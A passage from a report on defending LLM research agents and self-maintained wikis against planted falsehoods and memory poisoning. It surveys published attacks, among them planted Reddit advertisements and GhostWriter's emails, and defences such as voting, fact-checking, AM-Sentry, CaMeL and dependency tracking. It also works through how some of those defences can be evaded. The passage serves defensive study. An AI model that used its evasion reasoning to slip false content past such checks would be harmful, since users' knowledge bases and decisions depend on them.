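A capable model can do more than a filter, because it can compare a claim with its own knowledge and with whatever else is in its context window. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested this with trading agents that received false news. More capable models could catch stories that conflicted with the market indicators they were given, but an invented fact that conflicted with none of those indicators still succeeded 93 per cent of the time. This result fits the verification boundary, since the agents had no evidence to refute the claim. The test used plain falsehoods and one-off decisions.

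Even a check that caught every false claim would miss some attempts to mislead. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which true but distracting evidence lowered search agents' accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points.

### Filters that look for odd text

Some early attacks on retrieval systems used strings of words that a program had tuned to rank highly in searches. These strings were often gibberish, which a filter could detect because it has higher *perplexity* than fluent, ordinary prose. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next word of a text.

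Zhang and colleagues tested whether a filter for odd text could catch the false advertisements they had added to Reddit snippets in their study of deep-research agents. They compared 300 altered snippets with 300 unaltered ones of the same length, using three measures of how predictable the text was. The altered snippets were slightly more predictable on all three. A filter would therefore have tended to discard real comments, with their slang and typing errors, and keep the advertisements.

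Reversing the filter to catch unusually smooth text wouldn't help much. Given one altered and one unaltered snippet, the best of the three measures would correctly identify the altered one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Such a filter would also penalise people who write well.

A language model could check each snippet for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues estimated how many model calls this would add in the three systems they studied, but did not measure how well it would work. Screening only user-generated pages would add 7 to 11 per cent, and screening every retrieved page would add 33 to 61 per cent. A small classifier would need less computation, but somebody would first have to collect labelled examples of planted and honest comments, and advertisers could change their style afterwards.

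The researchers also tested whether a finished report would look odd. They compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question and found the two more alike than clean reports on different questions about the same topic. This is unsurprising, and two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. Also, a user who already had a clean report for comparison would not need the filter.

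### Refusing whole kinds of source

Blocking sites such as Reddit keeps an agent from picking up false claims in their comments. Zhang and colleagues tested the drawbacks of this approach on Co-STORM by blocking eight sites with user-generated content for all 176 questions. The block stops their attack by design, because it keeps the altered snippet from reaching the agent, and no report had named an invented product unless the agent had received that snippet.

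Co-STORM didn't search for replacements, so it worked with fewer sources. The average number of web addresses per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the number of citations from 14.9 to 12.9. A judge model's average score for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although the study's abstract describes the reports as degraded. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the score mostly reflects good writing, which a model can produce from almost any set of sources, and hardly reflects the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, but they didn't ask any users.

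The rule also misses false claims that people publish on their own sites. The false card-game title first appeared on a website that Stoner owned, and a dealer who exaggerates a heat pump's performance will do so on the dealer's site.

Some systems score sources by authority instead of blocking them. *Security of Deep Research Agents* describes AuthRank, which protects a system that analyses security threats. It scores sources in a similar way to PageRank, Google's original measure of a page's importance, and assumes that attackers find it hard to alter high-scoring sources. The Reddit attack shows that this assumption can fail, because a prominent site may let anyone write on it.

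Distrusting sources too much can leave an agent without the evidence it needs. Karunanidhi tested a memory system that ranked entries from untrusted sources lower. In one setting, this raised accuracy under attack from about 32 to 70 per cent. In another, the evidence for the right answers also came from untrusted sources. The agent retrieved none of it for any of 120 questions, and accuracy fell to about 4 per cent. A wiki made from web pages is closer to the second setting, because nearly everything in it comes from sources the user has not vetted.

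### Answering from each page separately

When a model reads ten pages together, one planted page can affect how it reads the other nine. For example, the planted page might present a false figure as a recent correction, making the accurate pages look outdated. *Isolate-then-combine* methods prevent this by having the model answer from each page separately and then combining the answers.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced an early method of this kind, RobustRAG. Its simplest version is a vote. Suppose an agent finds ten pages when it looks up the waiting time for Brantivel, and an attacker wrote two of them. Of the eight honest pages, six give 14 days, one gives ten days from an old label, and one gives no figure. If both planted pages give three days, the votes are:

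- 14 days: 6
- 3 days: 2
- 10 days: 1

The attacker could do slightly better by backing the ten-day figure, which would then have three votes, but 14 days would still win. In general, let *v*₁ and *v*₂ be the votes for the two most popular answers on the honest pages, and let *k*′ be the number of planted pages. The planted pages cannot change the winner if

*v*₁ − *v*₂ > *k*′.

The margin here is 6 − 1 = 5, which is more than 2, so the right answer is safe whatever the two planted pages contain. If only two honest pages gave a figure, both 14 days, the margin would be only 2 − 0 = 2, and the attacker could force a tie.

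Voting works for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers rarely match word for word. For free-text answers, one version of RobustRAG takes the keywords from each separate answer and counts each keyword once per answer, so a planted page can't gain influence by repeating a keyword. The model then writes a final answer from the most common keywords without seeing the pages again. Another version combines the model's predictions of the next word.

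In one test, Xiang and colleagues gave a small Mistral model questions about recent news from the RealtimeQA collection. Each question came with ten passages, one of which stated a falsehood. Without the defence, the model gave the planted answer 80 per cent of the time. With the keyword method, it did so 15 per cent of the time. Across the tests, RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

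The Mistral model answered 71 per cent of these questions correctly when there was no attack, but the researchers could prove mathematically for only 38 per cent that no single planted passage would make the answer wrong. That share fell as they allowed more planted passages, and reached zero when five of the ten passages were planted.

Later methods lose less accuracy. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each page separately, but then looks for the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are the same size, it chooses the one with higher-ranked search results. The model then reads the chosen pages together, so it keeps details that a keyword count would lose. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, biographies written this way scored 80.1 out of 100, compared with 61.2 for RobustRAG. The paper's main tests of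 resistance used hidden instructions, though it reports similar trends for false statements.

Two methods did well against planted passages in tests that measured small models' one-off answers. *RAGSentinel* (2026) cut the success rate of false passages from 38 to 3 per cent on one collection of questions, compared with 6 per cent for RobustRAG. On another, *PRA-RAG* (2026) held attack success to 1 per cent when a fifth of the passages were planted, although only 68 per cent of its answers were correct.

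### What voting assumes

Isolate-then-combine methods need genuine pages to outnumber planted ones. Shen and colleagues' main proof assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are planted and that the software is rarely wrong about whether two answers conflict. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) states that every combining rule of this kind performs worse once planted material is in the majority.

Xiang and colleagues defend the assumption for web search by arguing that an attacker would struggle to take over most of the top results. That argument is reasonable for a well-covered subject, but much weaker for the invented cryptocurrencies, card-game titles and new heat pumps discussed earlier, where one person may have written most of what a search can find.

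Voting also treats every page as an independent source. Nine copies of one press release get nine votes, although the corroboration calculation gives them the weight of one. An agent would have to group copies by origin before voting, and software that does this can misclassify honest agreement as a coordinated campaign. *GuardRAG* (2026) removes clusters of suspiciously similar documents. It would remove twenty gardening sites that all quote the Brantivel label but keep a single false page.

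Another approach, used in *RAGuard* (2026), is to remove one passage at a time and check whether the answer changes. This can miss planted passages that support each other, because the answer stays the same when only one of them is removed.

A false claim can also pass the comparison if no honest page discusses the subject. Shen and colleagues' method removes pages that contradict the majority, so it would not remove a page with a forged emergency number if no other page lists a number.

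Combining methods can also make things worse. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without adapted versions of several defences. Some defences caused the attacker's answer to appear where it had not appeared without them. A lower overall attack rate can hide these new errors.

A more basic difficulty for an agent that keeps a wiki is that these methods start with a question and several relevant pages, while the agent starts with one page that may contain dozens of claims. It would have to turn each important claim into a question and search for other pages before it could compare anything, and those steps are most of the work of fact-checking.

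### Fact-checking in five steps

Schlichtkrull proposes that agents check claims much as professional fact-checkers do, and divides the work into five steps. For the page on Brantivel, they might go as follows:

1. *Prioritise claims.* The agent picks out the waiting time, because an error there could make someone ill, and skips the colour of the bottle.
2. *Retrieve evidence.* It searches for the product label, the ministry's guidance and any existing fact-check of the claim.
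3. *Criticise the sources.* It finds out who runs each site and whether they sell the product or have published falsehoods before.
4. *Judge the claim.* It weighs the evidence and decides whether to accept the three-day figure. It also needs a rule for cases where the evidence conflicts or where there is none.
5. *Communicate the findings.* It tells the user what it accepted or rejected, and why.

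The first step saves work because most statements on a page are unimportant or uncontroversial. Looking for existing fact-checks can also save work, because false claims tend to recur. Schlichtkrull suggests consulting a fact-check database, such as Google's Fact Check Explorer. Such a database is unlikely to cover a pesticide or a heat pump that few people have heard of.

Existing automated fact-checkers are far from reliable. Schlichtkrull cites results from 2024 in which the best ones judged 60 to 65 per cent of real-world claims correctly.

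### Sixty false items and 19 models

Schlichtkrull also tested whether the results of such a check would help a model decide whether to pass a misleading text on to the user. In each of 60 scenarios, the model had a research task and a misleading text that it had supposedly found. Ten scenarios each covered charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. One text advertised an investment service with returns of 8 to 12 per cent a month. The texts contained plain falsehoods, and each decision was a one-off.

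Without help, the 19 models passed on between 61.7 and 98.3 per cent of the texts. Schlichtkrull then added a sentence refuting the text, a warning about its source, or both. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | No help | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
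| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| **Command R+** | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

Schlichtkrull wrote every fact-check and warning for the test, and all of them were correct. The experiment therefore measures how often models heed a correct warning, but not how often an agent could produce one. As a rough illustration, suppose GPT-4.1 had a fact-checker that found the refutation for 60 per cent of the texts and nothing for the rest. The model would then pass on 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 90 = 63 per cent of the texts, instead of 45 per cent.

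The test also contained no true texts, so it didn't measure how many accurate texts a warning would make the models reject. A model that rejected every text would have had a perfect score. This omission matters most for source warnings, which worked better than fact-checks for all 19 models. Unlike a fact-check, which addresses one claim, a source warning casts doubt on everything the source publishes, including what is true.

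The subject of the text made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 let through none of the ten healthcare texts but all ten charity appeals. Across all models, 99.5 per cent of the charity texts got through. A model may have enough medical knowledge to recognise a miracle cure as dubious, but it has no similar knowledge for judging an appeal from an unfamiliar charity.

Telling a model to be sceptical helped a little. Grok 3 passed on 91.7 per cent of the texts with a plain prompt and 65.0 per cent with the official prompt from its deployed version, which includes advice not to trust sources blindly. Most of that improvement came from other parts of the prompt, since removing the advice raised the figure only to 70.0 per cent. The advice made more difference when the model also had a fact-check, lowering the rate from 33.7 to 23.3 per cent.

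### Doubting a claim and using it anyway

All 19 models are now old. Later experiments used different tests, and their results suggest that an agent able to doubt what it reads can still fail to act on that doubt.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes 5,933 items that several models consistently recognized as misleading when asked directly. Deep-research agents that encountered these items while working could still adopt their false conclusions. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), models in simulated tasks acted on false notices after explicitly saying they distrusted them. Warning the models in advance protected them only partly. Additional training reduced the harm but could make models worse at legitimate tasks, depending on the model and the test.

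An agent may also see no reason to check. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed one plausible false article at the top of the search results for six frontier models. Their accuracy collapsed, even though they could freely open true articles on the same subject, and they did little extra searching. (*Is Deep Research Reliable?* found that search rank had little influence, so the position of the article may not explain this.)

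These were one-off tasks, but an agent could also rate a page as doubtful during an ingest and then summarise it as usual, which would make the rating useless. The agent's procedure would have to require different handling for doubtful pages, such as keeping an important claim out of the wiki until the agent has found a second source.

### Which falsehoods cost most to check?

For VEX-Bench, Huang and colleagues also had a judge model rate how much work it would take to verify each of their invented or altered articles. The ratings run from articles that can be checked in under a minute to articles with several claims that need an expert to check.

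The invented articles got higher ratings than the altered reports for six of the seven methods used to produce them. That makes sense, because a checker can compare an altered report with other coverage of the same event, while an invented event has no other coverage. The ratings were based only on the text, so they measure how hard an article looks to check. But articles with higher ratings also tended to contain more claims that a fact-checking agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could not confirm or refute.

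Altered reports may be easier to check and still escape detection more often. For one method of alteration, the fact-checking agent found support for 82.7 per cent of the claims, compared with about 96 per cent in the genuine originals. An agent that accepted any article with mostly supported claims would accept these too. To detect the alteration, it would have to find the particular sentence that someone had changed.

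Checking an article cost 17.9 cents on average. Nearly two-thirds of that went on web searches at 2.5 cents each, or between four and five searches per article. This is a serious burden for a platform that has to screen everything people post, but much less of one for someone who keeps a wiki, since the agent needs to check only the pages it ingests. At this price, checking ten articles a week would cost about $1.80.

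The cost objection is therefore weak for a small wiki, at least if four or five searches are enough to check a page. That may be enough for an article's main claim, but an agent that copies 30 figures from a data sheet would need many more. It would have to choose which figures to check, and a forger might hide the false one among those that seem unimportant.

### Searching the same web for evidence

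A fact-check can fail if the attacker has also planted the evidence. If an agent had looked up Stoner's card-game title, it would have found a press release and a Wikipedia article that confirmed it. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that attackers may target the sources that fact-checking systems rely on.

*Security of Deep Research Agents* reports that the ten agents it tested were worse at recognising suspicious evidence when several planted pages supported one another. An agent that checks a false claim against other pages may therefore become more confident in it.

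*ShieldRAG* (2026) presents a defence that searches for further evidence before it answers. With five planted documents, the attack succeeded in 58.0 per cent of cases at the evidence-search stage but in only 5.0 per cent of final answers, so the system evidently recovered from most bad searches. An agent that saved whatever the search returned would not have this chance to recover.

Checking works better when the evidence comes from a source the attacker can't edit. For Brantivel, that might be the official register of pesticides, which the agent should open directly instead of searching the web. *Fake News, Real Crashes* recommends that trading agents compare separate news feeds. An attacker would then have to plant the story in each feed, unless the feeds copy from the same agency.

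### New facts with only one source

The manufacturer's data sheet may be the only source for the minimum temperature of a heat pump launched last week, in which case an agent that keeps searching will find only copies of the sheet or nothing.

The agent can leave the figure out, or record it as the manufacturer's claim and search again a few months later, when a laboratory may have tested the heat pump. Recording it seems better for most subjects, although it leaves an unchecked claim in the wiki in the meantime. In Kwon's tests, most models treated a claim marked "reportedly" almost like an established fact, so the label alone may not stop a later session from relying on the figure.

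## Tracking sources and removing false notes

Some false claims will get past any check made when the agent reads a page, so people who keep a knowledge base also need ways to limit the harm from a false note and to remove it along with whatever the agent built on it. Gao and colleagues found that no single family of defences covers saving, retrieval and later behaviour, so a user will probably need several.

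### Rules on what the agent may save

A *write policy* defines which statements an agent may store, and a strict one can set conditions on the source. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every entry should have an authenticated source and pass an explicit authorisation check. It adds that using a stored value also requires checking its factual basis. A gardening site can pass the authorisation check because the user asked the agent to ingest it, and still give the wrong waiting time for Brantivel.

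A policy can also depend on how much harm an error would do. An agent might accept advice on tomato varieties from any site but take waiting times, telephone numbers and bank details only from official sources. Such a policy won't protect against false claims of a kind the user forgot to list.

### AM-Sentry's three levels

Torres and colleagues built AM-Sentry to protect office assistants from GhostWriter, their attack with planted emails and calendar invites. Before the agent saves an entry, a language model acting as a judge assesses it at one of three levels of strictness:

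- At level 1, the judge decides only whether the entry is likely to be useful.
- At level 2, the judge scores the entry's origin, trustworthiness, type and usefulness from 0 to 1, and fixed formulas turn the scores into a decision.
- At level 3, the judge scores seven points, including potential for harm, source and contradictions with other memories. The software rejects entries that score badly on harm or overall. A second judge then looks for signs that a planted instruction manipulated the first.

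Each level works with or without a retrieval screen, which makes six configurations. In the screen, a judge reads the memories the agent has just retrieved and drops any that are irrelevant, contain directives, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted source.

The policies differed greatly in how many planted messages they let into memory:

| Policy | Planted messages stored |
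|---|---|
| **None** | About 98% |
| **Level 1** | About 97% with GPT-5.4-mini, 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and nearly all with Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| **Level 2** | 71% at best with GPT-5.4-mini, 70 to 84% with Gemini, and little change with DeepSeek |
| **Level 3** | 15% on average with those three models, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B |

Without a defence, about 60 per cent of attacks changed the agent's behaviour. With level 3 and the retrieval screen together, fewer than 12 per cent did with each of the three stronger models, and 20 per cent did with Llama. The screen also made up for much of level 1's permissiveness, so that level 1 did about as well as level 2.

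Torres and colleagues measured usefulness with questions and tasks about a simulated working week. For A-Mem, the memory system they report in most detail, the stricter settings typically lowered the match between the agent's answers and the reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's choice of tools got only slightly worse. Usefulness fell more with Llama, because it also rejected legitimate messages. The attackers in these tests did not know about AM-Sentry. Torres and colleagues chose the weights in its formulas by intuition.

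### Would AM-Sentry stop a plain falsehood?

The messages in these tests mixed false statements with polite requests, so the results don't show how AM-Sentry would handle a false fact with no request attached. Its formulas suggest that level 2 would often let one through:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The agent saves an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. A fact therefore has zero vulnerability, whatever its source. If the judge rates the false waiting time for Brantivel as essential (utility 1) and its source as completely untrustworthy (trust 0), the entry's usefulness is 0.6, so the agent saves it. A forged support number has a vulnerability of at most 0.1, so it would pass in the same way.

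Level 3 is a closer check, but its scoring is lenient too. Suppose the false waiting time comes from an untrusted site, contradicts several existing notes and can't be verified. It scores 0 on those three points but can still score 1 each for being informative, having a clear use and not involving sensitive data. Its overall score is 0.5, above the threshold of 0.4.

The remaining checks are the second judge and the harm score, which is low for anything that could change the agent's behaviour. Most useful facts could do that, including the correct waiting time, so a judge strict enough to reject the false figure on these grounds would probably reject the true one too.

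The retrieval screen's rule on unverifiable claims from untrusted sources would stop more falsehoods, but in a wiki made from web pages it would also drop many true claims. The evidence therefore best supports using AM-Sentry against disguised instructions and false messages that would redirect an agent's actions.

### Source labels and careful wording

Labeling every sentence with its source would show what a bad source had contributed more precisely than the Hermes wiki's paragraph markers do. It would also make notes longer and give the agent more chances to cite the wrong passage. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record their evidence, treats an entry's conflicts with other entries and how it got into memory as part of its quality too.

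A label identifies the source but doesn't show that the source is right, and the note's wording can make this clear. "A gardening site gives three days" attributes the claim to its source, while "wait three days" presents it as fact. The agent could keep the claim, its source and its status (confirmed or unconfirmed) in separate fields, since Kwon found that doubt survived shortening better in its own field.

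How confidently a note is worded can affect an agent's later answers. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment, PASB, in which agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. Editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less.

Models can ignore labels, as they often did when Dash and colleagues marked text as untrusted and when Kwon marked claims with "reportedly". Having ordinary software act on the label is therefore safer than relying on the model to do so. The software can keep unconfirmed claims out of search results, or show users the word "unconfirmed" beside an answer.

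### Separate storage for unconfirmed claims

In a *quarantine*, the agent writes unconfirmed claims to a separate folder that ordinary searches skip. It moves a claim to the main wiki once it finds independent evidence. Until then, if a user asks about a heat pump released last week, the agent says that the wiki has no confirmed figure and offers to show the manufacturer's figure. Quarantine also delays true claims, and some of them will never get a second source.

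A milder method keeps everything in one store but ranks untrusted entries lower in searches. Karunanidhi tested this on Aegis, a memory product from Karunanidhi's own company, after adding 360 plain false statements to its store. A filter on incoming text had rejected none of them. Aegis ranks each memory by a weighted sum of its similarity to the question and the trust level of its source, along with some smaller terms. Ordinary conversation has a trust level of 0.7, and outside content has 0. If the other terms are equal, a trusted memory stays ahead of an untrusted one only while the untrusted one's advantage in similarity is less than

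0.7 × (trust weight) / (similarity weight).

With the product's default weights, this margin was 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false statements used the wording of the expected questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the ranking hardly helped. The agent answered 31.7 per cent of questions correctly with the ranking, 30.0 per cent without it, and 85.0 per cent before the attack.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544 and raised accuracy to 47.5 per cent. But the same weights hid all correct evidence when it came from untrusted sources, though the agent did say it didn't know in 96.2 per cent of its answers.

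Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of untrusted entries in the search results instead, but has not built this. Each search in the experiment returned 15 memories, three of them false on average, so a limit of 20 per cent would typically have removed nothing. Even a limit of one in 15 would have left room for one false statement.

### What screening costs when nobody attacks

*The Price of Safety* measured a retrieval screen's false alarms on 255 questions about five long conversations that contained no planted content. A model judged each retrieved memory without seeing the question or the memory's source passage.

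The screen increased token use by only 3.0 per cent and dropped only 2.2 per cent of the memories it judged. But each question called up ten memories, and 14.9 per cent of questions lost at least one. A blind audit of 50 dropped memories found good grounds for dropping only two. Accuracy still didn't measurably change, evidently because the other memories were enough to answer most questions. If a wiki has only one note on a subject, dropping it leaves no other notes to answer from.

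### Do strict rules defeat the purpose?

People keep these notes to collect new and specialised information, which strict rules tend to exclude. The findings that protection barely reduces usefulness don't resolve this objection, because they come from office messages and personal conversations, where trusted material could answer most questions. A wiki made from web pages has little such material.

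A reasonable compromise is to apply strict rules only to claims that could do serious harm. A false statement about the colour of a pesticide bottle may then stay in the wiki for years, but guarding against it would take more effort than it is worth.

### Controls on actions

Another approach limits what untrusted text can cause once it reaches the agent. CaMeL, a system from 2025, does this with two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads web pages and emails but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call. If a page contains an order to send money, the program has no step that would carry it out. Lin and colleagues classify CaMeL and two similar systems, FIDES and PCAS, as *information-flow controls*.

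Suppose the user asks such an agent to summarise the false page on Brantivel and save the summary. The program fetches the page, summarises it and saves the result, exactly as the user intended. The false sentence passes through all three steps without breaking any rule. Karunanidhi makes the broader point that these controls don't address false beliefs, because the false text never takes over the program.

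Controls of this kind can be costly, and the one that Zhang, Bertran and colleagues tested kept agents from finishing most ordinary tasks.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ShadowMem, a system that also guards actions. It keeps a separate record of security-relevant events while the agent works. Before each tool call, a judge checks this record and approves or blocks the call. This helps against attacks made of harmless-looking steps, such as finding a confidential document, looking up an outsider's address and emailing the document there.

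ShadowMem cut the success rate of such attacks from 100 to 8.3 per cent. Agents still completed 94.4 per cent of ordinary tasks, using about 7,000 extra tokens per task. ShadowMem's judge needed special training, because an untrained version blocked every ordinary task as well as every attack.

ShadowMem doesn't protect an agent's notes, despite its name. Wang and colleagues place memory poisoning outside its scope, along with harms that involve no tool call. For example, if an agent tells its user to pick tomatoes after three days, the judge has no tool call to block.

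### Carrying a trust label into later sessions

CaMeL tracks the origin of values while a program runs. If the agent saves a value in an ordinary text file, it can read the text in the next session but no longer has a record of where it came from. Saving a label giving the value's origin with the note would let CaMeL's controls work across sessions.

If the heating fails and the agent is about to send the user's address to the forged emergency number from the heat pump page, the software would detect that the number came from an unvetted page. It could then ask the user to confirm the number first. Lin and colleagues describe a similar system, PerMIT, in which the user confirms an exact value for use with a particular tool. If the agent only tells the user the number, the software can still show the label as a warning.

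The label has to survive rewriting. Louck, in work from 2026 that Lin and colleagues describe, studied three ways in which a claim can lose its untrusted status. The agent may summarise the claim in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat it, or several planted sources may seem to confirm it. A simple safeguard is to give each note the lowest trust level of anything it draws on:

trust(note) = min(trust of its sources)

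A spraying calendar made from the user's own planting dates and an unvetted web page would then count as unvetted. But most of a wiki would soon have the lowest level, so the label would no longer help to tell notes apart.

Louck's design instead ties a claim's authority to its authenticated origin and raises that authority only with explicit endorsement. According to *Ground Truth First* (2026), no attack succeeded against the design in Louck's evaluation. But the design controls what a claim is allowed to influence and doesn't ensure that the claim is true, since a manufacturer can prove its identity and still exaggerate.

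### Human review

A person can also approve changes before the agent relies on them. Lin and colleagues cite VerificAgent, in which people check candidate memories and then freeze the approved set. In a wiki, this soon becomes a burden. If ten sources a week each change ten pages, reviewing the 100 page changes at two minutes each takes more than three hours a week.

Reviewers may also approve whatever looks plausible. "Wait 3 days (ministry guidance)" looks like a good note, and a reviewer who glances at a list of changed files has no reason to question it. If the original passage were shown beside the note, the reviewer would see that the agent had turned "growers increasingly report" into a flat statement and left out the web page. But the reviewer could not tell from the passage that the page itself is wrong.

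Review is likely to work better if the reviewer has a short list of specific checks instead of a general question about whether the notes look right. The software could list new telephone numbers, doses, dates and payment details for the reviewer to check against official sources. Ten checks at three minutes each would take half an hour.

### Withdrawing one source from five notes

When the user discovers that a page was false, deleting the note made from it may not be enough. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment with agents that learn new skills from old ones. Removing only the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, but also removing everything derived from them recovered more.

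Suppose a wiki has two saved sources on Brantivel. The false web page gives a waiting time of three days and mentions that Brantivel kills aphids. The manufacturer's leaflet also mentions aphids but gives no waiting time. The agent has written five notes:

| Note | What it depends on | Sources that would be enough | After the page is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.** Wait three days before picking | The page | The page | Falls |
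| **2.** Brantivel kills aphids | The page or the leaflet | Either one alone | Survives |
| **3.** Spray on Monday, pick on Thursday | Note 1 | The page | Falls |
| **4.** Brantivel is the best aphid spray for people who pick twice a week | Notes 1 and 2 together | The page | Falls |
| **5.** Buy Brantivel for the aphids | Note 2 | Either one alone | Survives |

If the user deleted only note 1, the false waiting time would remain in notes 3 and 4. If the user deleted everything connected with the page, notes 2 and 5 would be lost too, although the leaflet supports them. The graph avoids both errors because it distinguishes notes that need only one of their two supports, such as note 2, from notes that need both, such as note 4.

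A surviving note may still be false. If the leaflet's author had copied the web page, notes 2 and 5 would have no independent support and should also be removed.

The software must also detect loops of support. Suppose the agent later reads its own calendar and records note 3 as further support for note 1. The two notes then seem to support each other, even without the page. The software should keep a note only if its support leads back to a source outside the loop.

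### Truth maintenance systems

Computer scientists worked out this kind of bookkeeping long before language models. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) described a program that stored the reasons for each belief. It marked a belief "in" if at least one set of reasons held and "out" otherwise. When an assumption changed, the program followed the recorded reasons to update the marks, without letting beliefs support one another in a circle.

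Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) describes a program that records the smallest sets of assumptions that would support each belief, much like the third column of the table. To withdraw the page, the program removes every set that contains it and keeps any note that still has a set left. Storing these sets makes it quick to compare different assumptions, but the number of sets can grow exponentially.

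*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents. Once someone has identified a faulty memory, the software traces the claims, plans, tool calls and later memories that depended on that memory. It keeps those with independent support and has the agent redo only the steps needed for a correct answer.

A test of the method used GPT-4o on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support tasks in which a faulty memory had already caused a wrong answer. The faults included planted, outdated and badly summarised records. The method corrected 85.3 per cent of the answers. Having a model judge what to repair corrected 77.3 per cent, and erasing the whole memory corrected 40.7 per cent.

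The test for independent support was lenient. It kept any item that had one unaffected source, even if that source supported only part of the item. Of 143 later memories that might have needed removal, 141 passed. A rule like this could wrongly keep note 4, because one of the note's two supports leads back to the leaflet.

### Why prose hides dependencies

The software that drew each conclusion gave Doyle's program the reasons for it. An agent writes a paragraph with dozens of passages in its context window, and Liu and Zhao found that agents often cite the wrong ones. A dependency graph built from these citations would therefore have many wrong links.

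A source can also influence a note without adding a sentence to it. An agent that has read "three days" might omit a general warning to wait two weeks after spraying. When the user withdraws the page, no label shows that the warning is missing.

A cautious solution is to record everything the agent could see while writing a note as a dependency of that note. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that does this so that it can delete private information completely. When its developers deleted 1 per cent of the messages in a set of conversations, the system also deleted 3.8 per cent of the derived memories if the agent had written from four messages at a time, and 73.0 per cent if it had summarised whole sessions.

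Simple probability explains the smaller figure. If each message has a 1 per cent chance of deletion, a memory that depends on four of them is lost with probability

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9 per cent.

When an agent reads more before it writes, withdrawing a source removes more notes. This is another reason to ingest sources one at a time, as Karpathy prefers, although if an agent rereads old wiki pages during an ingest, its new notes also depend on the sources behind those pages.

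### Repairing or rebuilding

Rebuilding the notes from the raw sources, without the false one, avoids the need to trace dependencies. An LLM wiki suits this because the agent never changes the saved sources. Selective repair makes sense soon after an ingest, when the log still lists every page that the source affected. Rebuilding is safer once the agent has rewritten those pages several times or used them to write others, because no one can be sure which sentences came from the false source.

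In tests by Wang and colleagues, 26.6 per cent of the corrected tasks failed again after selective repair when the agent repeated the last request with the repaired memory. When the agent redid nearly all its steps, 7.1 per cent failed again, but it needed about 24 model calls per task instead of six.

A user who keeps dated copies of the wiki can often avoid a full rebuild. Suppose the false page was the 60th of 100 sources. The user can restore the copy from just before the agent ingested it and have the agent ingest the 40 later sources again. Lin and colleagues point out that a restored copy must also exclude anything deleted after it was saved. Otherwise a falsehood that the user had already removed could return.

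Rebuilding the knowledge base from its raw sources loses the user's corrections and saved answers unless they are among those sources. The agent may also make new mistakes as it rewrites the pages. The user has to know which source was false, because an agent that ingests it again will probably write the same false note.
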